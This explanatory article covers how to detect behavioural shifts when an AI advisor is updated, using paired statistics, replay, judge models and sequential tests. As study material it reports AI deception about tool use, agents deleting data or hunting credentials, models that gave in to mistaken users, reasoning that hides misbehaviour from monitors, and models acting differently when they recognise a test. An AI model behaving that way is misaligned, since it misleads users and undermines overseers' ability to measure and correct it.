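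Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability the advisor gives that its answer is right, and *o*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For forecasts, *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability the advisor gives for the event, and *o*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and an advisor that always gives 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose both versions get eight out of ten questions right. The old version assigns 80% confidence to every answer. Each right answer adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each wrong one adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so its Brier score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. The new version assigns 99% confidence to every answer. Its right answers add almost nothing, but each wrong one adds 0.98, which raises the score to 0.196. The new version is as accurate as the old one but overconfident. Because lower accuracy also raises the Brier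 score, testers should report accuracy alongside it.

### The benefits office reaches a verdict

The hypothetical office tests both versions on 200 archived cases, 50 matched pairs, and 30 pressure cases. A matched pair passes if its two answers are the same when they should be, or different when they should be.

| | Items | Old version right | New version right | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Negative flip rate |
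|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archived cases | 200 | 168 (84.0%) | 178 (89.0%) | 9 | 19 | 4.5% |
| Matched pairs | 50 | 41 (82.0%) | 44 (88.0%) | 2 | 5 | 4.0% |
| Pressure cases | 30 | 26 (86.7%) | 17 (56.7%) | 11 | 2 | 36.7% |
| All items | 280 | 235 (83.9%) | 239 (85.4%) | 22 | 26 | 7.9% |

The new version has a higher average and does better on archived cases and matched pairs. But it gives in to a mistaken caseworker in 13 of the 30 pressure cases, compared with 4 for the old version. Pressure cases make up about a tenth of the test but account for half of the negative flips. Their relative flip rate is 0.98, so the old version's resistance to a particular caseworker gives almost no reason to expect that the new one will resist too.

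The average rose only because the office happened to include so many archived cases. If each type of item had counted equally, the average would have fallen from 84.2% to 77.9%.

The office then tests the new version on neutral counterparts of the 11 pressure cases that flipped from right to wrong, and it gets 10 of them right. The new version can evidently apply the rules but abandons them when a caseworker insists. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since 11 answers flipped in this direction and only 2 in the other.

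Before the test, the office set a hard limit on severe failures, as Abbas and colleagues do. It considers wrongly refusing support to a family severe, and it set the limit at 5 failures in the 30 pressure cases. The old version meets this limit and the new one does not, so the new version fails even though it handles routine claims better. If the office had chosen the limit after seeing the results, staff who wanted the upgrade could have argued for a looser one.

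### Replaying real conversations

A test like the office's covers only situations its designers thought of, whereas replay uses real ones. The tester takes past conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new version write the next reply.

Comparing logs from before and after an update is less reliable, because users' questions change too. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) tracked 20 types of misbehavior in ChatGPT, such as deceiving users about tool use. For the typical type, the rate varied more during a single model's service than between models, though changes to the system prompt may account for some of this.

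Williams and colleagues at OpenAI replayed de-identified conversations from users who had allowed this use of their data. They searched the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior, then finalized the instructions for the judge models that would count each known kind. After the release, they ran the same judges on real conversations to check their forecasts. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series.

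OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that when the rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, a set of deliberately difficult prompts, covers only some of the types of misbehavior studied. On those, replay was right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%. Replay's median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

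Overall, however, replay was no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than this assumption on 11 of the 20 types of misbehavior, but not on average. Many rates had barely changed, and replay introduced errors. It was more accurate on 8 of the 11 types whose rates had changed substantially. Those types are the ones that matter for detecting drift, but nobody knows in advance which they will be.

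The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model does arithmetic in its web browser and presents it as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay setup and the live product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results, although they had revised their software after the model's release.

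OpenAI used replay again to compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra. Both models continued the same 54,218 tasks that employees had given to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, while another model simulated the responses of outside tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without asking, 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. Although the total fell, one category again got worse, with the monitor flagging Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

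Astra's actual advantage may be smaller than the difference in these counts. The monitor looked for misbehavior in the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the system card that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehavior than Sol's does. Some of the decline in flags could therefore be misbehavior that the monitor missed. Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags. The system card does not compare the forecast with Astra's behavior after release, so the evidence for replay's accuracy still comes from the GPT-5 models.

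An institution can replay its own past conversations if privacy rules allow it. Outsiders without logs can use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would behave better, and they were right 63.9% of the time. Their average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data.

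The digital bank Nubank screens new versions of its customer service agents with simulated conversations. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a batch of 100 takes less than ten minutes, and the screening caught a faulty server configuration before customers encountered it. But many of the agents' tools return made-up data during these tests, so the tests don't check the bank's underlying systems.

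Replay has limits as a test of advice. OpenAI regenerates only one reply per conversation, so it doesn't see how a user would have responded to the new version. It also doesn't expect replay to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Replayed conversations usually don't come with a known right answer, so someone still has to judge whether the new advice is better.

### Who grades the answers

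A program can check whether the advisor wrote "eligible" or "not eligible", but a person has to grade the explanations. Graders should see the two versions' answers in random order, without knowing which version wrote which. At least two people should grade some of the same answers to show how often they disagree.

Because human grading is slow, many testers use a judge model, an AI model that grades another model's answers. The judge's provider can update it too, which may change the scores even if the answers stay the same. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in judges that scored essays. All five changed how severely the judge graded, but in no consistent direction. Agreement between raters improved when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4 as the judge, then fell by more when Sonnet 4.6 replaced 4.5.

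*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes a system that picks the best 30% of a set of proposals. When Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 as the judge, 59% of the selection changed, and the new judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score.

For this reason, the same version of the judge, with the same instructions, has to grade both versions of the advisor. Suppose last year's judge gave the old advisor's answers an average of 7.8 out of 10, while this year's judge gives those same answers 7.0 and the new advisor's answers 7.3. Under this year's judge, the new advisor scores 0.3 higher than the old one, although comparing its 7.3 with last year's 7.8 would make it seem worse. The institution can run this check only if it has saved the old answers. OpenAI similarly runs older models through its current tests for each system card and warns against comparing scores from different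 cards.

An AI judge's grading depends on its instructions as much as on its model. *Who Drifted* (2026), a paper on distinguishing changes in the judge from changes in the system being tested, simulated judge drift partly by telling the same judge to reserve its top score for flawless work. An institution can detect such shifts by having the judge periodically regrade a fixed set of old answers. If the scores move, the judge or its instructions must have changed.

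A judge that stays the same can still become less accurate. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that a judge may agree less with human graders when the cases it receives change. People should therefore grade a sample of the answers at every update.

A comparison can be unfair even when the same judge grades both versions. If the judge favors long answers and the new version writes longer ones, it will seem to have improved. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that stronger judges were less biased by an answer's length and its position in a comparison, but some bias remained. Having a judge grade each answer several times helped little when its errors were correlated.

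### Leaked and outgrown tests

A test leaks when its questions or answers get into a model's training data. The new version may score higher because it was trained on the answers, which hides any decline in its judgment on new cases. Published appeal decisions are especially risky for the benefits office, since they may already be in the training data. Private files are safer, provided the contract bars the provider from training on them. The office can also change names and amounts, recalculate the right answers, and check whether the score drops.

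Another precaution is to keep part of the test separate from the training data. To test whether Astra resists attempts to bypass its safeguards, OpenAI took half of the prompts in each set from an attacking model that had not contributed to Astra's training data. If a model does well only on the half that resembles its training data, it has learned to handle familiar prompts without learning the general skill.

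Tests also become less informative as models improve, because a test can't show which version is better when both get nearly everything right. OpenAI dropped two of its tests of malicious instructions hidden in documents and tool outputs because recent models had mastered them. An institution looking for regressions has more reason to keep its easy questions. If the advisor has answered 99% of routine claims correctly for a year, a sudden drop to 93% is obvious, and those claims are probably most of its work. The institution should add harder questions and have both versions answer the full set, so that the old and new results remain comparable. When OpenAI replaced two biology tests, it similarly reported their results one last time alongside those of the new tests.

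### Testing the model or the product

Most institutions will run their tests through the API, because software can send hundreds of questions in minutes. But the results may not hold for the app that their staff or clients use, as the tests of GPT-4o on delusional conversations showed. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found the same problem. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), which looks at health advice, explains that researchers can imitate only some of an app's settings, because companies don't document everything they add.

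The product layer can considerably change a comparison between versions. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks designed to invite mistakes such as unauthorized purchases. Without an instruction on when to ask for the user's approval, GPT-5.6 Sol caused a bad outcome in 18.8% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 3.4%. With the instruction, which users get by default, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. Someone who tested the models only without the instruction would have expected the update to cut bad outcomes by more than 80%, but users would have seen a cut of about 60%.

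A mistake in the test setup can also look like a change in the model. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected the health scores it had published for Astra because it had run the test with the wrong configuration. The benefits office should therefore record the system prompt, reasoning effort and tools for every run, and keep them the same for both versions unless the update itself changes them. It can run the full test through the API with the settings its caseworkers have, then enter a few dozen of the questions, including pressure cases, into the product by hand. If the answers differ, those from the product better reflect what caseworkers will see.

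## How small a shift can a test reveal, and what can hide one?

The benefits office's new version gave in to so many mistaken caseworkers that the decline was easy to see. A drop of two or three percentage points is harder to interpret, because an unchanged model's score can move that much between runs. Whether a test can reveal such a drop depends on how many questions it has, how many answers the tester collects for each question, and how the tester compares those answers.

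### A drop of three points

Suppose an institution asks both versions of its advisor the same 400 questions. The old version gets 340 right (85%) and the new one 328 (82%). Thirty answers go from right to wrong and 18 from wrong to right. The 3-point drop may reflect a real decline or chance.

The simplest analysis ignores the flips and treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. It divides the drop by its standard error, which measures how far the difference typically strays by chance:

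$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{old}}(1-p_{\text{old}}) + p_{\text{new}}(1-p_{\text{new}})}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1275 + 0.1476}{400}} \approx 0.026$$

Here *p* is each version's share of right answers and *n* is the number of questions. The result, *z*, is 0.03 / 0.026, or about 1.1. Testers usually call a difference significant when *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens in 5% of comparisons when nothing has changed. A *z* at least this far from zero occurs in about 25% of such comparisons, so this unpaired test gives little reason to suspect the new version.

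However, both versions answered the same questions. Some questions are easy for both and some are hard for both, and this shared variation inflates the standard error without reflecting any difference between the versions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore recommends a paired analysis, which takes the difference between the versions on each question and computes the standard error of those differences. In the example, the standard error falls from 2.6 points to 1.7, and *z* rises to about 1.7. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time.

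For answers that are simply right or wrong, McNemar's test gives nearly the same result from the flips alone:

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}} = \frac{30 - 18}{\sqrt{48}} \approx 1.7$$

Here *b* counts the answers that went from right to wrong and *c* those that went from wrong to right. The 352 questions on which the versions agree do not enter the calculation. If the versions are equally accurate, a flip is as likely to go one way as the other, so the 48 flips behave like coin tosses. Getting 30 heads in 48 tosses is only mildly surprising.

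Some researchers use a slightly more cautious formula. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) subtracts 1 from the gap between *b* and *c* before squaring it:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{11^2}{48} \approx 2.5$$

This value would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant. Both formulas are approximations that work poorly when few answers flip. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, switches to exact coin-toss probabilities when there are fewer than 25 flips. In the benefits office's pressure cases, 11 of 13 flips went from right to wrong. If flips in either direction were equally likely, the exact probability of a split at least this uneven would be 2.2%.

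If the institution had asked 1,600 questions and seen the same proportions, with 120 flips to wrong and 72 to right, *z* would be 48 / √192, or about 3.5. Chance alone would produce a value at least that large less than once in 1,000 tries. The drop would still be 3 points, but the institution could be confident that it was real.

The same arithmetic gives a test's resolution. By the usual convention, this is the smallest true shift that the test would detect in 80% of attempts, which is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 to reach significance, plus 0.84 so that four tests in five get there). The 400-question test can therefore resolve a drop of about 4.8 points. Miller's formula for planning a test turns this around:

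$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, v}{\delta^2}$$

Here *v* is the variance of the differences between the versions (0.119 in the example) and *δ* is the drop the institution wants to detect. Detecting a 3-point drop takes about 1,040 questions, and detecting a 1-point drop takes nine times as many.

An institution can estimate a test's resolution before it has any flips to count. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) examined paired comparisons between many models and found that *v* is usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is one model's accuracy. For a model that answers 85% of questions correctly, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.128, close to the value in the example.

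### Asking the same question again

Part of the variance comes from the model's own randomness. Asking each question *K* times and averaging the scores shrinks this part:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{old}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{new}}^2}{K}\right)$$

The *σ*² terms are the noise in each version's answers. The remaining term, *ω*², reflects how much the real difference between the versions varies from question to question, and repeating the questions does not reduce it.

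Wang found that answer noise typically accounts for most of the noise in paired comparisons, so averaging repeated answers can help a great deal. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, two typical models have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaged answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

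The table applies this to the example, assuming that three quarters of the paired variance is answer noise:

| Test | Answers per version | Standard error (points) | *z* for a 3-point drop | Resolution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 questions, unpaired | 400 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 7.3 |
| 400 questions, paired | 400 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| 400 questions asked four times, paired | 1,600 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
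| 1,600 questions, paired | 1,600 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 2.4 |

For the same number of answers, new questions are better than repeats. But someone has to write each new question and establish the right answer, while repeating an old one takes only another request.

No single number of repeats suits every test. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that models recommend, withdrew its earlier fixed repeat counts because they rested on synthetic data, and now derives the number from a pilot run. Miller's similar rule is to stop adding repeats once the remaining answer noise is small compared with the variation between questions.

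Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero as a shortcut for removing noise. When the advisor answers with a single word, a question it used to get right 60% of the time becomes always right at temperature zero, and one it got right 40% of the time becomes always wrong. This turns the randomness into variation between questions, which no number of repeats can average out. Temperature zero can also hide a decline. If the advisor's chance of giving the correct answer, "yes", falls from 90% to 60%, it still answers correctly every time at temperature zero, while users at ordinary settings get four times as many wrong answers.

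### Related questions and many categories

These formulas assume that each question provides independent evidence. Suppose the 400 questions are 200 cases, each worded two ways, and both wordings always flip together. Then there are only 15 independent flips to wrong and 9 to right, and *z* falls from 1.7 to 1.2.

Miller's remedy is to group related questions into clusters and calculate a standard error that accounts for how strongly the answers within each cluster are correlated. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, this correction tripled the standard error for Anthropic's models, making the test about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions. Facchini's stricter test made the same kind of correction by treating the founders' names as the sample.

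Testing more categories makes a false alarm more likely. If an institution divides its 400 questions into 20 categories and tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, even if nothing has changed. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each category is tested at the 0.25% level.

The correction makes small categories nearly useless. A category of 20 questions would reach the 0.25% threshold only if at least 10 answers changed from right to wrong, and it would need even more if any changed from wrong to right. Choosing a few important categories in advance and giving each more questions works better. The benefits office's result for pressure cases, at 2.2%, would just miss the 1.7% threshold for three categories. But the office had singled out those cases and set a limit on failures before the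 test, so it can reasonably use the 5% threshold for them.

The same problem arises when an institution compares several candidate replacements. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) ranks six open models on 1,497 shared questions, which gives 15 pairs to compare. It finds that claiming one model is better than another requires both a paired analysis and a correction for the number of comparisons.

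Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars are unreliable for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. This is another reason to use exact probabilities for a small category, such as one with about 30 pressure cases.

### Looking every day

An institution that monitors its advisor adds new results every day and may test the accumulated results for significance each time. Repeated testing raises the rate of false alarms above the usual 5%, which holds only for a single test on a sample whose size the tester fixed in advance. As results accumulate, *z* fluctuates at random, and each extra test is another chance for it to be beyond 1.96. If the institution keeps testing indefinitely, it will eventually get a significant result even though the model hasn't changed.

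*Who Drifted* reran an ordinary *z*-test on a judge model's grades every time a new grade arrived. On streams in which nothing changed, the test raised a false alarm 75% of the time with one dataset and 67% with another.

A betting game avoids the problem. A tester starts with $1 and, at every flip, bets a quarter of her money that the flip will be from right to wrong. She wins that amount if it is and loses it if the flip is from wrong to right. When the advisor hasn't changed, both directions are equally likely, so on average she will still have $1 no matter how long she plays.

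It follows that she has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If the chance were higher, she could stop whenever she got there and end up with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. So she can check her money after every flip and raise the alarm at $20, and the chance of a false alarm stays below 5% forever. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) states the general rule:

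$$P\left(\text{the money } M_t \text{ ever reaches } \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\right) \le \alpha$$

Here *α* is the false-alarm rate the tester is willing to accept.

In the 400-question example, 30 wins and 18 losses leave her with 1.25³⁰ × 0.75¹⁸, or about $4.55, which is short of the $20 she needs. With 1,600 questions she would have about $430. If wins and losses came at steady rates, she would reach $20 after about 790 questions, whereas a single planned test would become significant after about 510. She therefore needs roughly 50% more questions to be free to check the results at any time.

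### The sequential auditing test

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, turned this idea into a test for language models and presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The auditor sends each prompt to the old and the new version, and a program scores both answers from 0 to 1 for some behavior, such as toxicity. The bettor's money then changes as follows:

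$$W_t = W_{t-1} \times \frac{1 + \phi(b_t) - \phi(b'_t)}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

The old version's answer to prompt *t* scores *b*<sub>t</sub>, and the new version's scores *b*′<sub>t</sub>. The function *φ* is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts which scores are typical of each version, and is used to set the bets. The auditor can permit small changes by setting the tolerance, *ε*, above zero. Dividing by *e*<sup>ε</sup> then makes each bet slightly unfavorable, so the money tends to grow only if the versions differ by more than the tolerance.

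To test this, Richter and colleagues took three open models (a Llama, a Gemma and a Mistral) and removed their safety training in stages, saving ten versions of each. With zero tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. It needed fewer prompts to detect versions that had changed more.

They also ran the betting test 24 times per model on two samples from the same unchanged model. It gave one false alarm for Llama and none for Gemma or Mistral. An ordinary test repeated after every batch of 25 prompts gave two false alarms for Llama, two for Gemma and none for Mistral. These differences are too small to prove much, and the main support for the betting test is the mathematical guarantee.

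A tolerance that is too wide can hide a large change. In one experiment, Richter and colleagues set the tolerance to how much a model's translations changed when worked examples were added to the prompt. When they compared Llama 3 8B with Aya-23-8B, a model built for many languages, the test nearly always found a difference within 100 prompts. When they repeated the comparison with larger models, switching from Llama to the other model raised the average translation score from 0.079 to 0.123, but the test found no difference in up to 600 prompts. Worked examples improved the larger Llama almost as much as switching models did, so the tolerance was wide enough to hide a gain of more than 50%.

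Like the cheaper monitors, the test raises an alarm for improvements, as it did for Aya-23-8B. Richter and colleagues warn that the test is not designed to find highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only a rare phrase triggers. *Who Drifted* found a related problem in its own monitor. When it simulated a mild decline on a single topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, while one that tracked each topic separately did.

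### Calibrating a test

In October 2026, Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford University, checked a test of AI models the way a laboratory checks a scale, by seeing whether it gave the same reading twice and whether it measured known quantities correctly. The test measured what he calls disposition, a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests.

Kaplan used two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which cannot. Thirty questions asked whether the model would turn down resources or influence beyond what its task required. Another 30 asked whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each question came in six wordings, which he counted together as one piece of evidence. He added 35 harmful requests, and another AI model classified every reply as aligned or not.

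Kaplan ran a null test on 40 combinations of model, training and settings. On the first set of questions, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected from a 5% false-alarm rate. The repeat runs of GPT-3.5 in 2023 served the same purpose on a smaller scale.

Kaplan trained the models on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying the share that was subtly harmful from none to all. He compared each trained model with one trained only on correct answers, because even harmless training can change a model. With reasoning on, training on only harmful answers reduced Qwen's rate of aligned answers to the first set of questions from 96.6% to 84.5%. In a preliminary run, alignment fell by about 18 points, but the average over seven traits, including alignment, did not change detectably.

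Kaplan reports that his test can detect shifts of a few percentage points, but only in the best conditions. On the first set of questions, the smallest shift it could detect was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, 6.5 to 8 points for Qwen with reasoning off, and 8 to 11 points for Llama. On the 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points, so the test could easily miss a serious decline.

Most of the noise came from the models' randomness. The classifier contributed only 2% to 16% of it, so adding questions would improve the test more than finding a better classifier.

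Rare failures are the hardest to track. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a failure rate of 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each version. By the usual 95% standard, an advisor that makes no severe errors on 400 questions could still make one in every 134.

Kaplan also reports how large a shift each finding of "no change" could have missed. He takes the 90% confidence interval for the shift and finds the smallest range centered on zero that contains it. When 25% of the training data was harmful, Qwen with reasoning off dropped 4.7 points, which was not significant. But the interval ran from a drop of 9.2 points to a gain of 0.3, so a decline of 9 points remained possible. In the 400-question example, the interval runs from a drop of 0.2 points to a drop of 5.8. That result is not significant at the usual level, but the institution would be wrong to report that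 the advisor is unchanged.

### Why an imperfect judge can still measure change

Kaplan argues that a judge model doesn't need to be better than the model it grades, as long as it grades both versions of that model the same way. Its errors then affect both scores and largely cancel.

Suppose the judge passes a share *s* of the good answers and, by mistake, a share *f* of the bad ones. If the true share of good answers goes from *a*<sub>old</sub> to *a*<sub>new</sub>, the measured change is

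$$(s - f)\,(a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}})$$

If nothing has changed, even an inaccurate judge will measure a change of zero. If there is a real change, an inaccurate judge makes it look smaller but doesn't reverse its direction. For example, if a judge passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, a fall in the share of good answers from 85% to 75% would show up as a drop of 7 points instead of 10. Kaplan's classifier for medical advice flagged only 77% of answers already known to be harmful, so his figures for harmful advice are too low.

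The errors do not cancel if the judge cannot detect any of the change. For example, a judge that cannot recognize an outdated dosage will not notice when an advisor starts recommending one. The errors also do not cancel if the new version's style makes the judge more lenient, because *s* and *f* are then no longer the same for both versions.

A test can miss a change in the judge itself if it regrades few answers infrequently. *Who Drifted* had a judge regrade a fixed set of answers that people had already rated, then replaced the judge with a newer model. With 200 answers and frequent regrading, its betting test detected the replacement in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 answers and infrequent regrading, it detected the replacement in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

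### A shift that reasoning hides

Kaplan's most striking result came from testing the same trained versions of Qwen with reasoning on and off. The table shows the drop in aligned answers to the questions about resources and influence, compared with versions trained only on correct advice. It also shows the share of new medical questions that the models answered harmfully.

| Harmful share of the training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
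|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in points, Qwen with reasoning | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Drop in points, Qwen without reasoning | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |
| Drop in points, Llama | – | – | 18.6 | 26.5 | 30.6 |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen with reasoning | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen without reasoning | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until 90% of its training data was harmful. At 75%, the bound on any change was 2.9 points. But when Kaplan switched reasoning off, the same weights gave a drop of 30 points, so the bound applied only with reasoning on. It also didn't account for differences of up to 3 points between servers.

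Readings of Qwen's internal state confirmed that the training had changed the model. At 75% harmful data, the reading for power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its value at 100%. But training on correct advice had already moved the same reading about twice as far as the harmful content then moved it, without making the answers less aligned. Internal readings can therefore show that a model has changed, but showing that the change is bad requires a comparison with harmless training. Taking these readings also requires access to the weights, which customers of commercial models don't have.

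A little reasoning hid most of the shift. At 75% harmful data, the drop was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens of reasoning, even though Kaplan usually had to cut the model off before it finished. When he replaced the reasoning with dots or a repeated sentence, the drop was about 15 points, compared with 23 for no reasoning in that experiment, though the effect of this filler text is less certain.

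Qwen did not appear to be concealing bad intentions, since less than 2% of its replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. Kaplan suggests that the harmful examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason first. Reasoning may also give the model's original safety training a chance to take effect. His experiments don't settle which explanation is right.

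He recommends testing models with reasoning both on and off. This matters for advisors because providers change the setting, as Anthropic did when it lowered Claude Code's default effort in March 2026. An update could alter the weights with no visible effect until a later change to the reasoning setting exposes the shift. Customers who can't switch reasoning off can at least test at the lowest effort available.

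Testers also need to count the questions a model fails to finish answering. Kaplan discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked those questions again, and he later found signs that this had hidden part of the shift.

The study shows that reasoning can hide drift, but not how often this happens. Kaplan deliberately induced the drift in two models that are tiny by current standards and did not test provider updates or closed models. Most of the training mixtures, including the 90% mixture where the shift first appeared, had only one training run. Risky financial advice had a similar effect on Llama, but the effect on Qwen with reasoning on was small and disappeared when Kaplan excluded replies that took no position. Nobody has yet shown whether reasoning hides drift this well in the large models that people use for advice.

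### Tests that a model recognizes

A test can also mislead if the model recognizes it and behaves differently. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, and leading models performed well above chance. The four open models rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation about 80% of the time. However, a model that can spot a test when asked does not necessarily notice one while answering.

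According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would be unreliable. Kaplan identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6.

The evidence on whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers manipulated a model's awareness of being tested. In some, this changed how safely the model behaved, although the size and direction of the change varied between models. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing thoughts about being tested from a model's reasoning could increase covert actions. But Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on open reasoning models.

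In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when it suspected a test and in 39% when it did not. The suspicion may not explain the difference, since some tasks may both look more like tests and be easier to handle safely. In one case, the model reasoned that it was in a test, guessed that it was supposed to pour a dangerous liquid, and poured it.

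The main danger in comparing two versions is that one may recognize tests more often than the other. Suppose a model behaves unsafely at DeepSeek's two rates, and an update raises the share of test questions it recognizes from 10% to 50%. Its measured rate of unsafe behavior would fall from 37.5% to 31.5%, even if its behavior with real users stayed the same. This drop would hide a real rise in unsafe behavior of similar size. Recognition did differ between versions in OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, where GPT-6 Astra showed signs of suspecting a test more than three times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

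Two AI judges rated Kaplan's own questions an average of 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like tests. But the most test-like questions about resources and influence showed no less drift than the others, which suggests that recognizing the questions as tests did not shape the main result.

He also cites an experiment in which he put 100 harmful medical exchanges into the conversation before each question. For 75% of the questions, more than in any other condition, Qwen's output mentioned being tested, yet the answers did not drift. Kaplan finds this somewhat reassuring, but the model could equally have behaved well because it treated the questions as a possible test.

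None of this covers a model that hides a shift on purpose, which Kaplan did not study. He suggests defending against this by drawing test questions unpredictably from real use and by reading the model's internal state, but customers of a commercial advisor can use only the first method.

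## Can people notice the shift for themselves?

Most people who consult an AI advisor judge it by whether its answers seem as good as they used to, and will never run a test of several hundred questions. These impressions have some value, since users were the first to notice the shift in several of the documented incidents. But people can miss a real decline or report one that never happened.

### Trust learned from an older version

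People may miss a decline in answers they have stopped checking, as the user who checked only pension answers did. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, studied this problem in classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories. Their compatibility score is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. The rest, which the new version gets wrong, are the negative flips.

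In the benefits office's test, compatibility was 95% (159 of 168) on archived cases but only 58% (15 of 26) on pressure cases.

Suppose an advisor gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and a user answers those 20 herself. An update then raises the advisor's accuracy from 80% to 85%. If its 15 errors are all among the questions she answers herself, compatibility (the share of previously correct answers that stay correct) is 100%, and she still acts on none of its wrong answers. If all 15 are among the 80 questions on which she trusts it, compatibility is 81%, and she acts on 15 wrong answers.

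*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a workshop paper on the same research, describes an experiment with this change in accuracy. Participants made 150 decisions with a classifier's advice. At the 75th, the researchers replaced the 80% accurate classifier with an 85% accurate one. Compatible updates improved the team's performance, while incompatible ones hurt it even though the new classifier was more accurate.

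The disruption was temporary, so people can adjust to a changed advisor. But the participants had good conditions for learning, with many similar decisions in quick succession and feedback on the results. A caseworker may wait months for an appeal ruling, and someone who takes bad advice on a contract may never find out it was bad.

Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary training methods did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes tasks. They propose penalizing new errors during training, which lets a developer choose how much accuracy to trade for compatibility.

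Even a user who checks every answer would need a long time to notice a moderate decline. If she asks 20 questions a day and accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, she will see an average of three errors a day instead of two. She would need to check about 680 answers from each version, or 34 days' worth, to detect that difference reliably.

### Changes that people enjoy

Flattery is hard to catch because the person receiving it may like it. TechYes' *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong* reports that users in the trial before launch reacted well to the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the model "too sycophant-y and annoying" after the update. A milder version might have drawn few complaints.

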